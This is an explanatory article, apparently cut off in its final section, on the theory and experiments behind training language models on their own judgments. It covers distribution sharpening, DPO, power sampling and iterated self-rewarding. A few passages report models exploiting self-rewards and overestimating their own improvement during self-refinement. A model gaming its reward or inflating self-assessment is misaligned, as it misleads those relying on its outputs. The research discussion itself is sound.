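# Does training a language model on its own judgments only sharpen what it already tends to say?

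## What does it mean for a model to train on its own judgments, and what is "sharpening"?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions or work through problems in a way people find useful. This second phase, called post-training, needs some signal of which responses are good. The signal usually comes from people comparing responses or from an automatic check, such as checking against the known answer to a mathematics problem. People are slow and expensive, and most tasks have no answer key, so researchers have also tried taking the signal from the model itself. The model writes several responses, a score computed from the same model ranks them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

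One objection to training a model on its own judgments is that it can only rearrange what the model already contains. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls this the distribution sharpening hypothesis, under which post-training makes the model surer of outputs it already found plausible and adds no fundamentally new behaviour. "Sharpening" has two meanings in this literature, and the hypothesis is a much stronger claim under one than under the other.

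### A model as a distribution over responses

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the first token has probability 0.6 and the second then has probability 0.5, the two-token response has probability 0.3. The program produces an answer by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. "Base model" here means the model just before the self-training under discussion, even if developers have already trained it to follow instructions.

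Temperature is a setting that changes how a program samples tokens from a model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. Below 1, it raises each next-token probability to a power above one and rescales, so that two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. Raising the probability of every complete response to a power and rescaling over all responses gives the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two operations are not the same.

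Sharpening the distribution over whole responses can have a different effect from lowering the sampling temperature. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so the single A response has probability 0.4 and each B response has 0.2. The A response is therefore the mode, or most likely response. Squaring the response probabilities and renormalizing raises it from 0.40 to 0.57. Halving the temperature instead squares and renormalizes the first-token probabilities, which lowers the A response to 0.31. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) give the general rule that the gap between the two operations depends on how widely the possible continuations spread after each token, which a token-by-token adjustment does not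 take into account. When theorists write about sharpening, they nearly always mean sharpening over whole responses.

### Preference pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

Much post-training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response won. To train on these pairs, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score, or reward, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. The older method fits a separate reward model to these pairs, then trains the language model to produce responses with a higher average reward.

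Maximising reward with nothing to hold it back ends badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible solution puts all the model's probability on the single response with the highest reward, and that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the base model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference's, multiplied by a strength called beta. This objective has an exact optimum:

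trained probability = base probability × exp(reward / beta) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches that distribution. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

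In this formula, only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every response's reward changes nothing after rescaling. The reward dominates when beta is small, and the model stays close to where it started when beta is large. The base probability is a multiplier, so a response that starts at zero probability stays there whatever its reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removes the separate reward model by solving the formula for the reward. This gives reward = beta × log(trained probability ÷ reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so the shared term cancels, and each pair can train the language model directly. An update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, each measured against the reference,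 and gives more weight to pairs that the current model still ranks in the wrong order.

### One round of self-judging

In DPO as first described, people label the pairs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave that job to the model in training. They started from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and ran a loop:

1. Generate a new prompt in the style of some existing human-written ones.
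2. Sample four responses from the current model.
3. Ask the same model to score each response from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, three times over, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and drop the prompt if they tie.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO, then go back to the first step with the updated model as both writer and judge.

The first pass gave 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. DPO uses only the order within each pair, so it makes no difference to the update whether the winner scored 5 against 1 or 4 against 3.7. The pairs also don't determine how far training should go. If a response wins every comparison it appears in, the DPO loss keeps falling as its probability grows relative to the loser's, so how far the model moves depends on beta, the learning rate and when the experimenters stop.

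In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model judged individual responses itself, but most of the standard behind its judgments came from people. Before the loop began, the researchers trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of scoring, which they kept only where the scores ranked responses as human annotators had. People also wrote the rubric, which had five criteria: relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A different, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, a model from another company, compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop.

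### Where the score comes from

A self-reward is any score for a response that can be computed from the model alone. The many that researchers have tried fall into three broad kinds.

A **likelihood** score is the log-probability that the model gives to the complete response. It is the simplest choice and the one theorists prefer. Each extra token multiplies the response's probability by another number below one, so long responses tend to score worse than short ones. Some methods divide the score by length to compensate.

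A **confidence** score measures how peaked the model's next-token distributions were as it generated a response. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when probability is spread out and near zero when one option has almost all of it. Two tokens at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08 bits. RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), rewards low entropy. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses self-certainty, the average distance of the next-token distributions from a uniform one, as its only reward. A related method scores a response by whether its final answer agrees with the majority of the model's other attempts.

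**The model as judge.** The model reads a finished response together with some instructions and returns a verdict, as in the loop above. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this approach earlier. A model receives a conversation, two candidate replies and one of 16 written principles, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the preference label. Those labels covered harmlessness, so a model's judgments were already shaping values as well as answers. The judge was typically a separate pretrained model, so the judgments were only loosely the model's own, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

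None of these scores measures whether a response is right or good, but they are used in the hope that they track quality closely enough to be useful. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, says that training on a model's own judgments requires good behaviour to be easier to verify than to generate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards based less on independent evidence are more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation by the model.

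### Two senses of "only sharpens"

In the narrow sense, which I'll call likelihood sharpening, the self-reward is the model's own log-probability.

With that reward in the formula for the optimum, the exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving the base probability raised to the power 1 + 1/beta. Tomihari and Sato prove as a corollary that training a model on its own log-probability under a KL penalty has exactly this power distribution as its optimum. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, allows any reweighting that rises with the model's own probability and widens the ratio between likely and unlikely responses. In both cases, the ranking of responses by probability stays the same.

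Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening broadly, as any process that tilts the base model toward responses with a higher self-reward. They list likelihood, confidence and models acting as judges among the possible rewards. Sharpening in this sense can change the base model's ranking of responses by probability.

For example, a base model might give the three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If beta is 1, likelihood sharpening squares these to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 and divides them by their sum, 0.38. If the same model, as judge, scores the answers 0, 0 and 2, tilting with the same beta multiplies the original 0.2 by exp(2), about 7.39, leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, and divides all three by their new sum, 2.28.

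| Answer | Base model | After likelihood sharpening | Judge's score | After tilting by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.65 |

(One column sums to 1.01 because of rounding.) With the same base model, penalty and formula, likelihood sharpening roughly halves the third answer's share, while tilting makes it the most likely of the three. This doesn't require an extreme score. With beta at 1, the third answer overtakes the first once its score is more than 0.92 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.5 ÷ 0.2. An answer that started at one in a million would need a lead of about 13, and a loop that samples four responses per prompt would almost never produce that answer to be scored.

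Confidence rewards are closer to likelihood but not identical to it. Self-certainty depends on how concentrated the next-token distribution is, not on which token is sampled from it. A response can therefore include an unlikely token early on, continue through text where every next token is nearly certain, and score higher than the model's most likely response.

In the broad sense, then, "self-training only sharpens" is true almost by definition. The backwards formula from DPO shows that for any trained model that gives some probability to everything the base model does, beta times the log-ratio of the trained model to the base model is a reward, and tilting the base model by that reward gives exactly the trained model. This also holds for a model that learned from human labels or from checked mathematics, so the tilted form rules out nothing. The claim then adds only that the reward came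 from the model, which is already given when a model trains on self-rewards. It is not quite true by definition because real training stops short of the optimum and updates on one set of prompts change behaviour on others.

The narrow claim predicts that every pair of responses keeps its order and that the log of the odds between any two is multiplied by the same factor, 1 + 1/beta. Researchers can check this directly, because calculating the base model's probability for a given response takes little compute. They can also compare a trained model with samples from the base model's power distribution, which Karan and Du's method approximates without any training. Or they can follow Mittal and colleagues, who run the same training procedure with the base model's log-probability as the reward and then with a reward for correct answers. In the three-answer example, the judge-trained model does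 not match the claim's predictions.

Papers in this area often move between the two senses without saying so. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the label "LLM-as-a-Judge Self-Reward" for a reward that is simply the model's log-probability, with no judging prompt. Huang and colleagues define sharpening broadly but prove their theorems for log-probability. They acknowledge this, calling that reward "stylized" and offering it as a starting point for studying judges. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent claim, that all "intrinsic" rewards converge toward sharpening the model's initial distribution. Their analysis covers rewards based on confidence and on agreement between samples, and it expressly excludes general self-rewarding of the kind Yuan and colleagues practise. Applying their conclusion to a model that judges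 its own responses requires assuming that the model's verdicts follow its likelihoods, which should be measured for each model.

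## How can a model improve if nothing is added from outside?

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, appears to rule out self-improvement. If facts can influence a trained model only through the base model, the trained model contains no more information about them than the base model did. Sampling adds random numbers, but these are unrelated to the facts. If a model's parameters contain no information about the date of a battle, writing and grading a thousand answers won't bring the model closer to the date.

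The theorem applies only to a closed loop, and most experiments, including Yuan and colleagues', don't close it completely. But models also improve in experiments where almost the only outside input is a list of prompts.

A model can't improve just by copying its own output. When it trains on an ordinary sample of that output, the sample becomes more likely and all other responses become less likely. The model produces each response exactly as often as its probabilities imply, so these changes cancel on average. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) makes this argument and tests it. The model's entropy stayed flat when each round used exact samples and a single training pass, but fell steadily under the standard recipe, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling and trains on the same samples twice. Any systematic change must come from a departure from exact copying. In self-training, the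 deliberate departure is selection, in which the experimenter scores the responses and trains the model on the highest-scoring ones.

Huang and colleagues accept that self-training creates no information and argue that the gain from selection is computational. The product of two large primes determines those primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. In the same way, a model's parameters may already determine a good response that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Huang and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge", a term from earlier research on training one network to imitate another. Self-training searches for such responses once and stores the result in the parameters, so the model can later produce them directly.

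### Easy to score, hard to find

With the likelihood score that the theory uses, scoring a response takes only one run of the model over the text. Finding the response with the highest score is much harder, because a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows 10^60 possible responses of 20 tokens.

Checking every candidate is the crudest way to find a model's likeliest response, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fast method works in general unless a large class of famously hard problems can also be solved quickly. Their proof uses a toy model that writes a string of plus and minus signs. All but the last two signs are fair coin flips, so the model is easy to sample from. Each flip also places one node of a network on one of two sides, and the probabilities of the last two signs depend on how many of the network's links run between the sides. The likeliest string therefore gives the split with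 the most links between the sides. Finding that split is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. This is a worst-case result, and everyday prompts may be much easier.

Huang and colleagues call a trained model (epsilon, delta)-sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − delta on all but a fraction epsilon of prompts. With epsilon at 0.05 and delta at 0.4, the trained model must give that response a probability of at least 60% on at least 95% of prompts.

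Delta doesn't need to be tiny, because greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, always finds the mode once the mode has more than half the probability. Suppose the mode has probability 0.6. The responses that share its first token then have a total probability of at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for all other first tokens, so greedy decoding picks the mode's first token. The same reasoning holds at each later step. Below one half, the guarantee fails. In the earlier example with the A and B responses, greedy decoding would start with B and miss the mode, but would find it once squaring had raised the mode's probability to 0.57.

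### What poor coverage costs

An algorithm that learns by sampling has to draw a good response before it can select it. If a response has probability p, the chance of missing it in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N, and about ln(1/f) ÷ p draws reduce that chance to f. A 95% chance of seeing the response (f = 0.05) therefore requires about 3/p draws.

| Probability of the response | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 4 draws |
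|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 0.0004% |

The last column uses the number of responses per prompt in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

Huang and colleagues summarise this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 ÷ (base probability of the mode). Prompts whose mode has a low probability dominate the average. If the mode has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the coefficient is the average of 2 and 100, or 51.

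They then prove a lower bound for any algorithm that can only draw prompts, sample responses from the base model and read off their probabilities. For some families of models, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

coverage coefficient × log(number of models in the family) ÷ epsilon²

with a further logarithmic factor in the denominator. Ten times worse coverage costs roughly ten times as many samples, and halving the share of prompts on which the model may fail costs roughly four times as many.

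When responses are long, a model has almost no chance of sampling the exact mode. If the tokens in a 500-token response average a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10^-23. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept any response whose probability is within a set factor of the mode's, so the probabilities of many near-best responses add together.

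They are optimistic about coverage in practice, partly because in 40 of 42 pairings of model and task, the model produced at least one correct answer in 50 attempts on more than 90% of questions. That is weak evidence about the coefficient, which concerns only the likeliest response, because many different responses can end in the same correct answer. Even random guessing would almost always get a true-or-false question right at least once in 50 attempts.

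A language model gives every possible string a probability above zero, because the softmax function computes each token's probability by exponentiating the raw scores and dividing by their total, and an exponential is always positive. Tilting can't raise a probability from zero, but this doesn't explain the limit of self-training, since every response is already in the model's support, the set of responses with a probability above zero. Some of those responses are still too unlikely to ever appear. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole response has a probability of 10^-300, and nobody will ever sample it.

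Probabilities of exactly zero come from the sampling procedure. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* points out that when this total is 0.95, a token with at least 95% probability is the only option at that step. Apart from such cutoffs, no response is outside the model's support, so the claim that self-training can't leave the support is true of any training. The limit that matters is coverage, because it determines whether a response will appear among the samples an experimenter can practically draw.

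### Two ways to train, and what exploration buys

Huang and colleagues analyse two families of algorithm. The first fine-tunes on best-of-N samples. It draws N responses from the base model for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and trains the model to imitate the kept responses. When delta is a fixed constant, the number of samples needed matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, but it can still be large. With a coverage coefficient of 100, epsilon at 0.1 and delta at 0.4, the theorem gives about 1,600 responses per prompt, times an unspecified constant.

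A refined version of the algorithm saves samples by deciding separately for each prompt when to stop. If the best response so far has a probability of one half, four draws are enough at this delta, because any likelier response would probably have appeared by then. If the best so far has a probability of one in a thousand, the algorithm takes about 1,600 draws. With this change, the number of samples grows as 1/epsilon instead of 1/epsilon². This is consistent with the lower bound, which assumes the same number of draws for every prompt.

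The second family trains on the reward itself, under a KL penalty. The DPO-style version needs only two responses per prompt, and it trains the model until the difference between their log-ratios to the base model matches the difference in their rewards. This version needs a gap between the mode (the most likely response) and the runner-up. If their probabilities are 0.0100 and 0.0099, making the mode 100 times likelier than the runner-up means raising the base probabilities to a power of about 460, which requires a KL penalty weight (beta) near 0.002. Best-of-N avoids this problem because, once both responses are in the sample, it picks the one with the higher reward however small the difference.

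Reward training has the advantage that it can explore. The algorithms discussed so far draw every response from the original base model, so they all need more samples when that model rarely produces the best responses. Huang and colleagues also analyse a method called XPO, which gathers new responses during training and adds a bonus for trying less familiar ones. The reward is still the original model's log-probability. Using the updated model to score responses instead raises separate problems.

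Suppose the mode has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and about 100,000 other responses have 1 in 100,000 each. The mode's probability is about 1 in 1,000 in the squared distribution and about 1 in 100 in the cubed one. Sampling from a partly sharpened model could therefore find the mode in about 300 draws instead of 30,000.

It is hard to reach the partly sharpened model when the mode has never been sampled. The model has to learn from the sampled responses what makes a response likely, and apply that to responses it never sampled. XPO's guarantee therefore depends on how well the family of models generalises in this way, and the coverage coefficient no longer appears in the bound.

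Huang and colleagues work out one case in full. Each response has d numerical features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The log-probabilities of a modest number of varied responses are enough to estimate the weights, and the weights show which response is most likely. In this setting, fine-tuning on best-of-N samples can need a number of samples exponential in d, while the exploration method XPO needs only a polynomial number. They call the example quite stylised, since anyone who could read the model's weights would just scale them up. Whether real language models generalise well enough for exploration to help is an empirical question, and their training experiments covered only best-of-N.

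Exploration weakens the idea that self-training can only reach what the model already produces. In principle, a model can move toward a response that it would never have sampled, though that response is still the base model's own mode.

### Picking the likeliest of 50

Huang and colleagues first tested selection without any training. They used four Microsoft Phi-3 models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), ProntoQA (true-or-false logic puzzles) and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with up to 256 questions from each. For every question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, selected one by self-reward, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding.

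They tried three self-rewards. The summary below is a count across their published results for all 42 pairings, with changes relative to greedy accuracy.

| How the response was selected | Pairings that beat greedy decoding | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Highest log-probability | 24 of 42 | +1.6% |
| Highest log-probability per token | 32 of 42 | +3% |
| Most common final answer | 40 of 42 | +11% |

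Selecting by log-probability beat a single random sample in every pairing, but greedy decoding, which needs no extra samples, was much harder to beat. The largest relative gain, 127% for Llama on physics, raised accuracy from 14.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four options, to only about 33%. Mistral's 26% gain on MATH raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. GPT-3.5 lost 12% of its greedy accuracy on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to base models too weak for their likelihoods to be a useful signal, and to selection favouring short responses that skip the reasoning.

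Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on their own best-of-50 responses. Over three runs each, Phi-3.5 Mini gained 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, relative to the base model's greedy accuracy. Mistral gained 8.9% on MATH, with a spread of 5.6 points, after a sharp initial drop that took about 90% of the training steps to reverse. Huang and colleagues chose pairings of model and benchmark where selection had looked promising, and they reported the best checkpoint from each run. The results therefore show that training can retain the gain from selection, but they give little evidence of how often it will.

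Training can also fall short because the architecture may be unable to represent the sharpened model. In one of Huang and colleagues' constructions, two possible first tokens have identical features, so the model always gives them equal probability. The most likely response begins with one of these tokens, so no parameter setting can give that response a probability above one half.

None of these experiments used the model as a judge.

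### Is the likeliest response a good one?

This theory is about reaching the mode, which helps only if the mode is a good response. Tomihari and Sato give an exact condition for improvement when the base model's response probabilities are raised to a gradually increasing power. As the power increases, the average true reward, such as accuracy, changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the current distribution, between the true reward and the base model's log-probability. Accuracy therefore rises only while correct responses have a higher log-probability, on average, than responses overall.

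Sharpening can make the correct answer more likely at first and then less likely. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the correct one has 0.35, and 25 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the correct answer to 0.43, mostly by nearly eliminating the unlikely errors. Raising the original probabilities to the fourth power instead gives it 0.37, and the tenth power gives it 0.21, because once the unlikely errors are almost gone, further sharpening mainly shifts probability from the correct answer to the wrong one that started ahead.

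Tomihari and Sato's experiments match the condition. They sampled from a copy of a model with random weights, using Karan and Du's approximate method for the power distribution. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, while accuracy on mathematics stayed at zero. With the trained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same method raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from 50.8% to 71.4%, although lowering the temperature alone had already reached 68.3%. They then fine-tuned the model on its own power samples for 500 other problems, without using an answer key. The fine-tuned model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at the lower temperature. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and they can't fully rule out that the benchmark problems were in the original training data, which would have inflated the probability of correct solutions.

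Huang and colleagues also found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in the cases they plotted, though they are less sure about ProntoQA. But the most likely response may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to one derivation that ends in 9, and 0.02 to each of thirty derivations that end in 7. The most likely response ends in 9, even though the answer 7 has a total probability of 0.6. Choosing the most common final answer selects 7, which probably explains much of that method's lead in the table above.

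In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), one model scored 54.2% on 500 mathematics problems with a majority vote and 29.2% with power sampling, which was no better than temperature sampling. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, power sampling did better than the vote, scoring 48.2% to 39.0%. A correct program can be written in many ways, so votes may split among correct programs, which doesn't happen when the answer is a number.

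Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) test the premise most directly in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that existing methods for sampling from the power distribution don't reach it within realistic budgets and mostly search for high-likelihood text. To target the distribution itself, they trained models toward the fourth power of the base model's distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward.

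Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, gained the most. Training raised its accuracy from a low-temperature sampling baseline of 75.4% to 78.4% on competition mathematics, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller Phi-3.5 Mini gained two points on mathematics and nothing on GPQA. Choosing the answer with the highest log-probability per token from several low-temperature samples came within two points of the trained model's accuracy in every case except Qwen on GPQA.

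Talwar and colleagues also found some support for hidden knowledge. After training toward a power of only 1.5, the Qwen model solved more of the mathematics problems at least once over many attempts, which suggests that mild sharpening brought out solutions it had rarely sampled before. But when they trained the version of Qwen without instruction tuning toward the fourth power, its responses became so short that they reported no score. Likelihood favors short responses, and the approximate samplers had avoided this problem only because they never got close to their target.

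## What happens when the sharpened model becomes the next judge?

In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the original base model scores every response throughout training. Yuan and colleagues' loop replaces the judge after each round, so a model that has already moved toward its own preferences scores the next responses. When the reward is likelihood, a short calculation gives the effect of replacing the judge.

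### Frozen and updated judges

Suppose each round starts from the previous round's model, and the KL penalty keeps the new model close to it. At the optimum, a round multiplies each response's current probability by exp(reward / beta) and rescales. A frozen judge always returns the base model's log-probability, so each round multiplies in the base probability raised to the power 1/beta. After T rounds, the model is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + T/beta. An updated judge returns the current model's log-probability, so each round raises the current distribution to the power 1 + 1/beta. These powers multiply, so after T rounds the exponent on the base distribution is (1 + 1/beta)^T.

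The table follows the first answer in the earlier example, where the base probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with beta at 1.

| Rounds | Exponent, frozen judge | First answer | Exponent, updated judge | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.87 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.9999999 |

A larger beta delays the split. With beta at 10, the exponents are 2 and 2.6 after ten rounds, but 4 and 17 after thirty.

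The compounding also depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If the judge updates but the penalty always uses the original base model, each new exponent is 1 plus the previous exponent divided by beta. With beta at 2, the exponent goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never passes 2. With beta at 1, it grows by one each round, as with a frozen judge, and with beta below 1 it grows exponentially.

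None of these schedules changes the order of the responses. Three rounds with an updated judge and beta at 1 have the same optimum as one round with beta at 1/7. If training reached its optimum exactly, one round with a weaker penalty could achieve anything that repeated rounds could. In practice, training works from samples, and each round makes the most likely response easier to sample in the next.

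### What the convergence theorems measure

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu and colleagues analyse the loop with an updated judge. Each round draws n prompts with two responses each and fits the new model so that its log-ratios to the current model reflect the difference between the current model's log-probabilities for the two responses.

They track the policy condition number, which is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient calculated with the current model's probabilities instead of the base model's. A model that is certain on every prompt has a condition number of 1. In the three-answer example, the number falls from 2 to 1.52, then 1.16, then 1.02 with the updated judge.

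Their first theorem concerns a single round. A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives at most half its probability to its own top response, the point at which greedy decoding loses its guarantee. In the hardest cases, the share of failed prompts is at least on the order of

√(starting condition number × log(number of models in the family) ÷ n)

leaving out logarithmic factors. With a condition number of 100, a log family size of 10 and 100,000 samples, this is about 10%. Reaching 1% would take ten million samples. The hard case consists mostly of prompts with one certain answer, which provide no information. On the few remaining prompts, one of M responses has probability 2/M and the others have slightly less than 1/M each, so finding the favourite takes many draws.

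The proof of this theorem uses a different test from its statement. In the proof, the new model fails when it gives at most half its probability to the base model's top response, and only the last step substitutes the new model's own top response. A procedure that ignored its samples and made one arbitrary response certain for each prompt would never fail the stated test, but it would fail the proof's test whenever that response wasn't the base model's top one. The bound therefore limits how reliably one round can find the base model's top response, which is close to what Huang and colleagues had already proved.

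The main theorem covers T rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − delta or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

1 ÷ (gamma × delta × √n) × [ 1/√c + √(starting condition number) ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top response on any prompt, and gamma is a margin between the top response and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting condition number, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues describe this as a contraction, in which the gap between the condition number and a stable level shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + √(nc) each round. They argue that self-rewarding works because the effect of a poor starting model eventually fades.

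The paper's own definitions make this result much weaker than it looks. The constant c covers the base model too, so the starting condition number can't be larger than 1/c. The term that shrinks with repetition is then never larger than the term that stays, so repetition can at most halve the bound. With c at 0.01, n at 10,000 and the largest possible starting condition number, the bracketed expression is 20 after one round and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. The formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the effect of the starting condition number gives zero or a negative number.

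Unless the margin is large, the bound also says nothing until n exceeds 1/c. For the earlier 500-token response, 1/c is at least 10^23.

The theorem also requires beta, the strength of the penalty in the proof, to be at most about 1/√n up to a constant, or roughly 0.01 with 10,000 samples. (The main text writes this strength as 1/beta.) The first round's exponent would then be about 101, and its exact optimum would already make the three-answer model nearly certain. At that setting, the later rounds mainly correct sampling error.

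The bound on the final model's confidence eventually stops depending on the starting model. In the exact calculation, though, the starting model still fully determines what the final model says, because every round moves toward the response the starting model ranked first.

### Self-consistency and correctness

These theorems guarantee that the model becomes consistent with itself, meaning that it gives most of its probability to whichever response it ranks first, whether or not that response is right. For instance, in the earlier example, a wrong answer starts at 0.40 and the right one at 0.35. With an updated judge and beta at 1, the probabilities change as follows.

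| Rounds | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The condition number improves every round, while accuracy improves once and then falls almost to zero. Tomihari and Sato's covariance condition determines when accuracy stops improving, but checking it requires the true answers. The self-reward inside the loop keeps rising both before and after that point.

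A falling condition number can't prevent collapse, in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases, although Fu and colleagues describe the contraction as a safeguard against it. A model that gives the same empty reply to every prompt has a condition number of exactly 1, and experiments with confidence rewards have produced degenerate models of that general kind. Fu and colleagues also say that their bound matches the leveling off of early gains in Yuan and colleagues' results, but Yuan and colleagues' model judged by a rubric, not by its own likelihood.

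Self-assessment and quality can also diverge when the judge gives actual verdicts. *Pride and Prejudice: LLM Amplifies Self-Bias in Self-Refinement* (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini revise their own text up to ten times on a constrained writing task, using their own feedback. As the revisions continued, the models' estimates of their improvement rose much faster than the true improvement. A case study of GPT-4 traced this to feedback that rewarded false positives. The models' weights never changed, so these results show that selecting by a model's verdicts can exploit the judge's errors even when the judge stays the same.

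### Ties

The margin gamma in the main theorem is the smallest log-ratio between the top response and the runner-up across all prompts and rounds. Fu and colleagues assume it is above zero. They argue that exact ties have "measure zero" in models with continuous parameters, meaning randomly chosen parameters would almost never produce one.

That argument doesn't cover near-ties. The bound divides by gamma, so two responses with probabilities of 0.300 and 0.299 make it about 300 times larger. One such prompt sets gamma for the whole theorem. A model's architecture can also force an exact tie, as in Huang and colleagues' construction with two identical first tokens.

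Exact sharpening preserves a tie, because two equal probabilities stay equal when both are raised to the same power. But training on finite batches introduces small errors. Suppose the first round turns a 50–50 tie into 55–45. With beta at 1, an updated judge scores the now likelier response higher, and the next three rounds take the split to 60–40, 69–31 and 83–17. A frozen judge still scores the two responses equally, so the split stays at 55–45. In general, an error in the log-odds grows by a factor of 1 + 1/beta each round with an updated judge and stays the same size with a frozen one.

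Errors of this size are common in small samples. If two responses are equally likely, 100 draws give a split of 55–45 or wider about 37% of the time. If their true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the less likely response leads in about 38% of such samples.

When the base model has no preference between two responses, the trained model may still become nearly certain of one, because sampling noise decided which response won and the loop amplified the result. A single run can't distinguish this from an intensified tendency, but a researcher can repeat the whole process with different random seeds. A response the base model already preferred should win almost every time, while each of two tied responses should win about half the runs.

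### An earlier account from the study of culture

Cognitive scientists studied a similar problem before anyone trained language models on their own output. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns from examples the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. Researchers use these chains to study how languages become regular as they pass between generations.

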